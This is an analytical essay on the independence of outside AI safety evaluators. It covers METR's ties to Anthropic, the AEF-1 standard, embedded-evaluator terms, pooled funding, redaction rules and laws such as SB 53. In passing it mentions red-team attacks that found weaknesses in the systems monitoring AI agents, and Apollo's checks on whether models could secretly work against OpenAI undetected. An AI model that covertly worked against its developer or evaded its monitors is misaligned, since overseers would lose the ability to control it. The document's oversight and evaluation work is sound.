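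Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a road map" for going faster. The second reason is fair if rapid progress is the danger. But the range from 1.3 to 3 leaves much to the evaluators' judgement, and one of them was discussing a job with the company. Evaluators' ties matter more when readers can't see all the evidence behind their judgement.

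### Whether the ties changed a finding

No published study seems to have shown that money, job prospects or access changed what an AI evaluator concluded. Bass and Gyges both base their arguments on the existence of such ties. Bak-Coleman maps the connections among twelve evaluation groups, their donors and the AI companies, and asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the charity were called "Carboniferous Giving". The comparison shows well why the public might distrust the evaluators, but it does not show that any of their reports is wrong. He says his point is about the structure and how it looks, not anyone's intentions.

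Some of METR's work is evidence against a strong bias towards Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on the danger that AI might speed up AI research, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR objected that Anthropic relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and overlooked one way research could already be accelerating. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR's staff more access than before.

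The November assessment is harder to interpret. METR also examined a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", which is a serious criticism of a safety publication. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may have been pleased to learn that its models were improving twice as fast as a year earlier. The criticism is therefore weak evidence that METR would publish a finding that frightened investors.

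METR has also done similar work at two companies. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system and also found several. The similarity of the results is only weak evidence that METR does not favour Anthropic, since the systems differed and the second team had an extra member.

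We can't tell from these examples how an evaluator without the same ties would have judged the same evidence. METR's criticism of Anthropic in May may still have been gentler than an unconnected evaluator's would have been. There are also no reports to compare from evaluators that a company never invited or stopped inviting. A better test would be to show the same results to evaluators who hope to work with a model's developer and to others who don't, then compare their verdicts. Researchers could not run that test on METR's November assessment unless Anthropic released the evidence it removed.

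## Rules that bind organisations rather than authors

Anthropic could remove evidence from METR's November report because METR had accepted terms that allowed it. Under different terms, the same evaluators could have published more of what they found, even with the same friends and job prospects. Governance rules work by changing such terms, regardless of who writes the reports.

AI companies and evaluators announced many organisation-level rules in 2026. Most are voluntary and too new to have much of a track record. Finance adopted similar rules for auditors and investment analysts more than twenty years ago, and researchers have since measured some of their effects.

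### The evaluators' own standard

Outside evaluators wrote the most detailed rules for their own work. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, published the AEF-1 standard. The evaluator Transluce founded and chairs the network, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR, SecureBio and RAND were also founding members, and the European AI Office endorsed key provisions of the standard, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). The main conditions below come from *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) and from Bak-Coleman, who quotes the clauses on control and conflicts.

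| Subject | What AEF-1 requires |
|---|---|
| Access | At least open-ended questions to the model, and ideally a view of its internal workings |
| Computing power | Enough to explore and to repeat tests |
| Time | Enough for a thorough assessment |
| Control (section 2.2) | The assessed company has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator |
| Autonomy | The evaluator decides the scope, the methods and how to present the results |
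| Conflicts of interest (section 2.4) | The evaluator clearly discloses potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation |
| Transparency | The evaluator explains its methods |

Evaluators fill in a checklist based on these conditions and publish it with their report. Most of the conditions bind the company as much as the evaluator, because only the company can supply the model and the time.

Bak-Coleman mainly objects that the checklist misses obvious conflicts. He imagines a man who co-founds an AI company with his sister, using their father's money. The man gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluator with a grant from their father's charity. While he is assessing the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary, plus shares. He also worries that he would lose future evaluations if his report were harsh, so he writes a favourable one and takes the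 job. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the checklist would catch any of this.

The checklist's question about employment did not cover the METR evaluator's job talks, and it also does not cover someone who left the company last month. The rules of journals such as *PNAS* cover the previous several years. Section 2.2 has a similar gap because it bars control by the assessed company but not by a rival. If OpenAI controlled an evaluator that assessed Anthropic, the evaluator would have to disclose any shares OpenAI held in it, but could still do the work. By contrast, two American heart associations count ties to the maker of a competing drug as relevant when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with such ties may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

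His other criticisms concern relatives, donors and future access. AEF-1 covers shares that a spouse or dependant holds directly, but not the sister's shares in his example. Donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The Forum could fix both gaps, and the one on recent jobs, by adding a few questions. Future access is harder to address because every evaluator hopes for it, so readers would learn nothing from seeing that hope declared in every report.

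People involved in AEF-1 had sent Bak-Coleman the standard in response to his first post, but none of them seems to have published a reply to his criticisms of it. They could point out that section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose any relevant conflict, even if the checklist doesn't cover it. METR did disclose the job talks, which the checklist didn't cover. The weakness of such a general clause is that evaluators decide for themselves what is relevant. Social media researchers who failed to declare company funding often thought the funding was irrelevant.

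In September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with stricter terms, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than a hundred people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories asked that no frontier company, including a rival of the one being evaluated, own or govern an embedded evaluator. They also asked that evaluators have no other significant business with these companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture, which helps Anthropic sell its tools to businesses, would probably fail the condition on other business.

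The signatories also wanted each company to give several evaluators access and let them disagree publicly. That would make it harder for one friendly evaluator to settle a question. It would also increase demand for evaluators' work, and the heads of several evaluation organisations signed the letter.

### Ownership and pay inside the companies

Rules about evaluators don't change the conflicts of interest that a company's own researchers face. A few companies have tried to give the final decisions to people who don't profit from them. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. Since a board can replace a chief executive, the trustees have some indirect influence over everything Anthropic does. But if a manager blocks a paper about lonely chatbot users, the trustees' independence makes no difference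 unless a director hears about it and cares enough to intervene.

OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation in October 2025. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors, and the foundation's safety and security committee can stop a model's release. On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not its shareholders' profits. OpenAI agreed these terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

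The rule about profits addresses a conflict of interest directly, though a director who wanted to launch a model could probably describe the launch as good for the mission. The foundation also has more money at stake than Anthropic's trustees. After the reorganisation, it owned about 26 percent of OpenAI, worth about $130 billion at the time. If stopping a launch lowered OpenAI's value by 5 percent, the foundation would lose $6.5 billion that it could have given away.

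Investment banking offers a precedent for changing pay and control within a company. In the late 1990s, banks advised the public on which shares to buy while earning fees from the companies that had issued them. Analysts at Merrill Lynch privately ridiculed shares they were recommending. In April 2003, ten banks settled with US regulators for about $1.4 billion. They agreed to stop tying analysts' pay to investment-banking revenue and to give bankers no say in which companies analysts covered. They also had to supply customers with research from independent firms for five years.

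*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) examined analysts' recommendations before and after the settlement and related rules. Before them, analysts whose banks did business with a company were more likely than other analysts to recommend its shares. Afterwards this difference disappeared, but those analysts were still reluctant to publish negative recommendations about the companies. The stock market had also crashed, which could have made everyone less optimistic.

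Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller deal with much of that problem in *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (2017) by comparing banks that had joined the settlement with banks that had not. Favouritism towards clients fell substantially in the first group and persisted in the second, although new industry-wide rules on analysts applied to both. The terms of the settlement therefore seem to have mattered, or perhaps the fines and bad publicity did.

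An AI company could copy the settlement by barring anyone responsible for revenue from setting safety researchers' pay, choosing their topics or reviewing their drafts. The analogy is imperfect because bank analysts wrote about other companies, whereas safety researchers write about their employer's own product. The researchers would also still own shares in the company unless it paid them in cash instead.

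### Who pays the evaluator

Outside evaluators need funding that they won't lose for writing a harsh report. The signatories of the Forum's letter asked for funding mechanisms that would assure evaluators of this, but did not choose one. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field still needed a viable business model (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

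Auditing has the same problem, since companies pay the auditors who check their accounts. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding huge debts. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bans auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The act also requires an audit committee of independent directors, rather than managers, to hire the auditor. The partner in charge of the audit has to change every five years, and a new public board inspects auditors' work.

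The evidence for the consulting ban is weaker than the Enron story suggests. In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) found no significant link between later corrections to a company's accounts and the fees it had paid its auditor to design financial computer systems or do internal audits, two of the services that Congress banned. Fees for some other consulting were associated with more corrections, and fees for tax advice with fewer.

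There is stronger evidence for inspection. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies in countries that let the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, inspect them with those in countries that did not. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a company might fail and reported more weaknesses in its financial controls. This suggests having someone occasionally repeat AI evaluators' tests or check their working papers, as well as asking who paid them.

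Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the audited company still pays its auditor. A stronger proposal for AI is a common fund. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, proposes that frontier companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund, because donations are too small and unpredictable to support the field. It calls for the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own safety association, to start the fund with money from its founding members.

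Suppose five companies each pay $20 million a year into such a fund, which gives one evaluator $10 million. If a company dislikes that evaluator's report and withdraws, the fund shrinks by a fifth, and the evaluator would lose $2 million if the fund cut every grant by the same proportion. Under a direct contract for the same amount, the evaluator would lose all $10 million. The company's withdrawal would also reduce the grants of every other evaluator, including any it liked.

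The best evidence for this idea comes from factories in Gujarat, India, which used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 plants. For about half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard. The plants then polluted less.

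The experiment changed several rules at once, so nobody can say how much the pool contributed. Random assignment may have mattered more, since an auditor can't win repeat business by pleasing a client who doesn't choose the auditor. A fund that paid for AI evaluations but let each company pick its evaluator would lack that protection. Random assignment would be difficult in AI because few organisations can test a model for knowledge of dangerous viruses. But the fund could at least choose among those that can.

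It also matters who runs the fund. The Frontier Model Forum's members are the companies to be assessed, and its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) treats outside assessment as an optional complement to the companies' internal teams, for use "where appropriate". The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate clearinghouse that would both fund and accredit evaluators. The forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* adds that no evaluator should depend on a single funder and that companies should hold no seats on evaluators' boards. A government could collect the money as a compulsory fee, which would also stop companies from leaving the fund when they disliked a report.

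### Access to models and staff

Pooled funding doesn't give an evaluator access to a company. Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 assumes an evaluator already has enough access to be worth checking. They ask who controls the computers, data and models, and whether the provider can take them away. In twelve African projects they studied, evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control these resources never achieved more than partial independence. METR has far more money than most of those projects, but it doesn't control Anthropic's models either.

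In October 2026, Anthropic described three levels of access for outside evaluators. The table is based on Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

| Level | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can dispute publicly | None named |
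| Third | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Much the same as the second level | METR |

At the third level, six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic's staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customers' data, legally privileged information and the design of its models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The same announcement listed four conditions for evaluating frontier models: expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. Evaluators at Anthropic's first level do not meet the last condition. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after its current review.

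OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November 2026, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is checking whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR has two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, which focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce is looking for gaps in the tests that OpenAI runs after training. Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI had earlier considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作*.

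Access varies among the four evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluator's team and chooses which employees they may interview. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical or security reasons or to protect its intellectual property. Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but much of its criticism rests on terms that OpenAI and the evaluators published.

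A company that chooses the interviewees has a good deal of control over an evaluation, even if it doesn't censor the report. If ten engineers work on a model's safeguards and two think the safeguards are failing, an evaluator who interviews three at random has about a 53 percent chance of meeting at least one of the two. If OpenAI picks the three, the chance may be zero. The signatories of the Forum's letter therefore asked for candid, one-on-one conversations with relevant staff, and METR made a similar request the day before Anthropic's announcement.

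Employees also have to feel safe talking to outside evaluators. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed the company had dismissed them over how they communicated with evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. CNBC reported that OpenAI disputed their account, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Either way, the dismissals may influence what an engineer decides to tell Apollo. The letter asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators, but it does not ask the same for employees who speak to them.

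### Control over what is published

Under the October terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. This gives Anthropic a reason to limit redactions, because readers will know to distrust the passage around a cut that METR considered unjustified.

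The November report on the speed of Anthropic's research shows how much depends on the categories. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed a statement in which Sam McCandlish described the work as separate from the embedded evaluations, and Anthropic had a broader right to remove non-public information from that work. METR concluded that there was no clear bottleneck to further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of the bottlenecks, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The October categories include customers' data, legal advice and some details of model design. An explanation of why research is speeding up doesn't obviously belong to any of these, so METR might have been able to publish more of it under the later terms, but nobody will know until the two sides disagree about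 a real case.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo protects unwelcome conclusions but lets the company withhold evidence for them. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may tell readers about the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

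This rule is reasonable because an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour, but it works badly for anything that only employees know. If an engineer tells Apollo that a manager cancelled a worrying test, there may be no document to prove it, and OpenAI would have to confirm an embarrassing fact about itself. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only that it had declined to confirm something.

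The Forum's letter would allow redactions only for a fixed period, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety. "Intellectual property" is broad enough to cover most of what Anthropic removed in November. A time limit would help because secrets about training methods lose their commercial value within a year or two, and the public could still use them after that to assess METR's judgement.

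Rules about redaction do not cover evidence that a company leaves out of its report, so a company could follow them fully and still withhold most of its evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, lists no redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on. But the risk report relied substantially on evidence that the public could not see, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

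### What the law requires

Few laws require independent evaluation of AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 136 provisions on evaluating AI. Ninety allowed or required developers to assess themselves, and thirty allowed an independent third party to do the assessment, with provisions that offered a choice counted in both groups. The provisions allowing third parties came mostly from banking supervision and data protection, where governments already had powers over auditors, and rarely from laws written for AI.

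The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a safety chapter for the most powerful models. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate these models. They can skip this step if the model is similar to one already known to be safe, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. Evaluators are supposed to get "appropriate" access, which the code doesn't define precisely. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the EU's AI Act in some other way.

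California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks from a new model, but does not require them to use any. Developers that redact a document the law requires must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation.

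Another California bill, SB 813, dealt more directly with who checks AI models. As introduced in 2025, it would let the attorney general license private bodies to certify models, and certification would give developers some protection in lawsuits. The attorney general could withdraw the licence of a body that was no longer independent of the industry. But developers would still choose among the licensed bodies, so each body would have a reason to be slightly more lenient than its competitors. The attorney general would have to notice this leniency before the bodies issued enough lenient certificates to do harm.

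In June 2025 an expert group convened by California's governor recommended a different way of reducing companies' control: legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test AI models in good faith, as software security researchers often have. A university researcher could then study a public model without the company's permission, an embedded role or a contract she hoped to renew. She still wouldn't have access to unreleased models, but this is one of the few proposals under which an evaluator would lose nothing by offending a company.

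### Who can revoke a rule

A company can rewrite its own rules when they become burdensome. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to define the ASL-4 safety level before any of its models reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 had launched with ASL-3 protections while ASL-4 was still not fully defined. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had made the promise outdated. It later added that the current policy defined which capabilities would trigger ASL-4, though the early-warning tests it had promised in 2023 were missing.

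More importantly, the February 2026 rewrite dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy lets Anthropic continue when rivals are close behind, which is when pausing would hurt its business most. Even if its argument about less careful rivals is right, Anthropic stood to lose money by keeping the pledge and also decided whether to keep it.

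OpenAI's commitments have moved in a similar direction. In September 2026, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic in giving embedded evaluators employee-like access. When OpenAI announced its assessments in November, it instead cited the voluntary accord that executives had signed at the White House. Mowshowitz thinks the assessments plausibly satisfy the accord but clearly fall short of Altman's pledge. He welcomes the choice of evaluators and hopes the first phase will lead to more access.

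The accord binds its signatories very little. The companies agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. NPR calls these steps voluntary and reports that evaluators have no uniform set of rules. A company could claim to have complied after hiring a sympathetic consultant for two weeks.

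Voluntary promises at least leave a public record. Anthropic had published the earlier versions of its promises, so journalists could show what it had changed, and Mowshowitz could compare OpenAI's terms with what Altman had written. But embarrassment is a weak penalty for a company whose customers mostly care how well its models work.

The 2003 settlement was much harder to escape because a court had approved it. In 2010, the banks and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, asked the court to relax several terms. The judge accepted most of the changes but, despite the regulator's support, refused one that would have let bankers and analysts talk more freely without a compliance officer present.

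Few rules in AI have that kind of backing. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the powers of its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent. OpenAI would risk a dispute with two attorneys general if it abandoned the terms it agreed in 2025. The companies regulated by SB 53 cannot repeal it themselves, though legislators can.

### From the question to the published paper

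A safety finding reaches the public only if someone asks the question, pays for the work, gives the researchers access and lets them publish. The table shows which of these steps each rule or proposal covers.

| Rule or proposal | Choosing the question | Paying for the work | Giving access | Publishing the result | Who can drop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Evaluator sets the scope | No control by the assessed company | Minimum access and time | Evaluator decides the presentation | Any evaluator or company |
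| The Forum's letter | Several evaluators cover different risks | No pay that depends on findings | Like that of senior employees | Limited, temporary redactions | Not binding |
| Anthropic's third level | METR can assess risks, incidents and practices | Not covered | Like that of risk staff | No veto, some redactions | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's terms for Apollo | Agreed claims about one kind of risk | Not covered | OpenAI can withhold information | Redactions and confirmation of interviews | OpenAI, after the pilot |
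| Pooled fund | Depends on who runs it | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Contributing companies |
| EU code | Severe risks | Not covered | "Appropriate" access | Barely covered | Companies that signed |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risks | Not covered | Not covered | No false statements, reasons for redactions | California's legislature |
| White House accord | Safety practices | Not covered | Not specified | Not specified | Companies that signed |

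Almost all of these rules concern evaluations by outsiders or reports about a particular model. None gives anyone outside a company a say over that company's research papers. Google could still ask its scientists for a more positive tone, and DeepMind could still delay a paper for six months, without breaking any rule in the table.

SB 53 comes closest, because its ban on false statements applies to whatever a company publishes and so would cover a research paper that misled readers about a catastrophic risk. But "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The ban would therefore not cover a paper that played down how many lonely users had become dependent on a chatbot. It also would not apply if a company decided not to publish a paper, since that involves no false statement.

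A company's board could set up a committee to hear appeals from researchers whose managers have blocked a paper. It could be similar to OpenAI's safety committee, which can stop a model's release. No frontier company seems to have a committee that hears such appeals.

METR's access to Anthropic may offer another route. The terms of that access let METR publish assessments of Anthropic's safety practices, which arguably include how managers treat unwelcome research. If an Anthropic researcher told METR that her paper on a serious risk had been waiting months for approval, METR could ask why and perhaps report the answer. But METR would first have to learn of the paper from someone whose salary and shares come from Anthropic.
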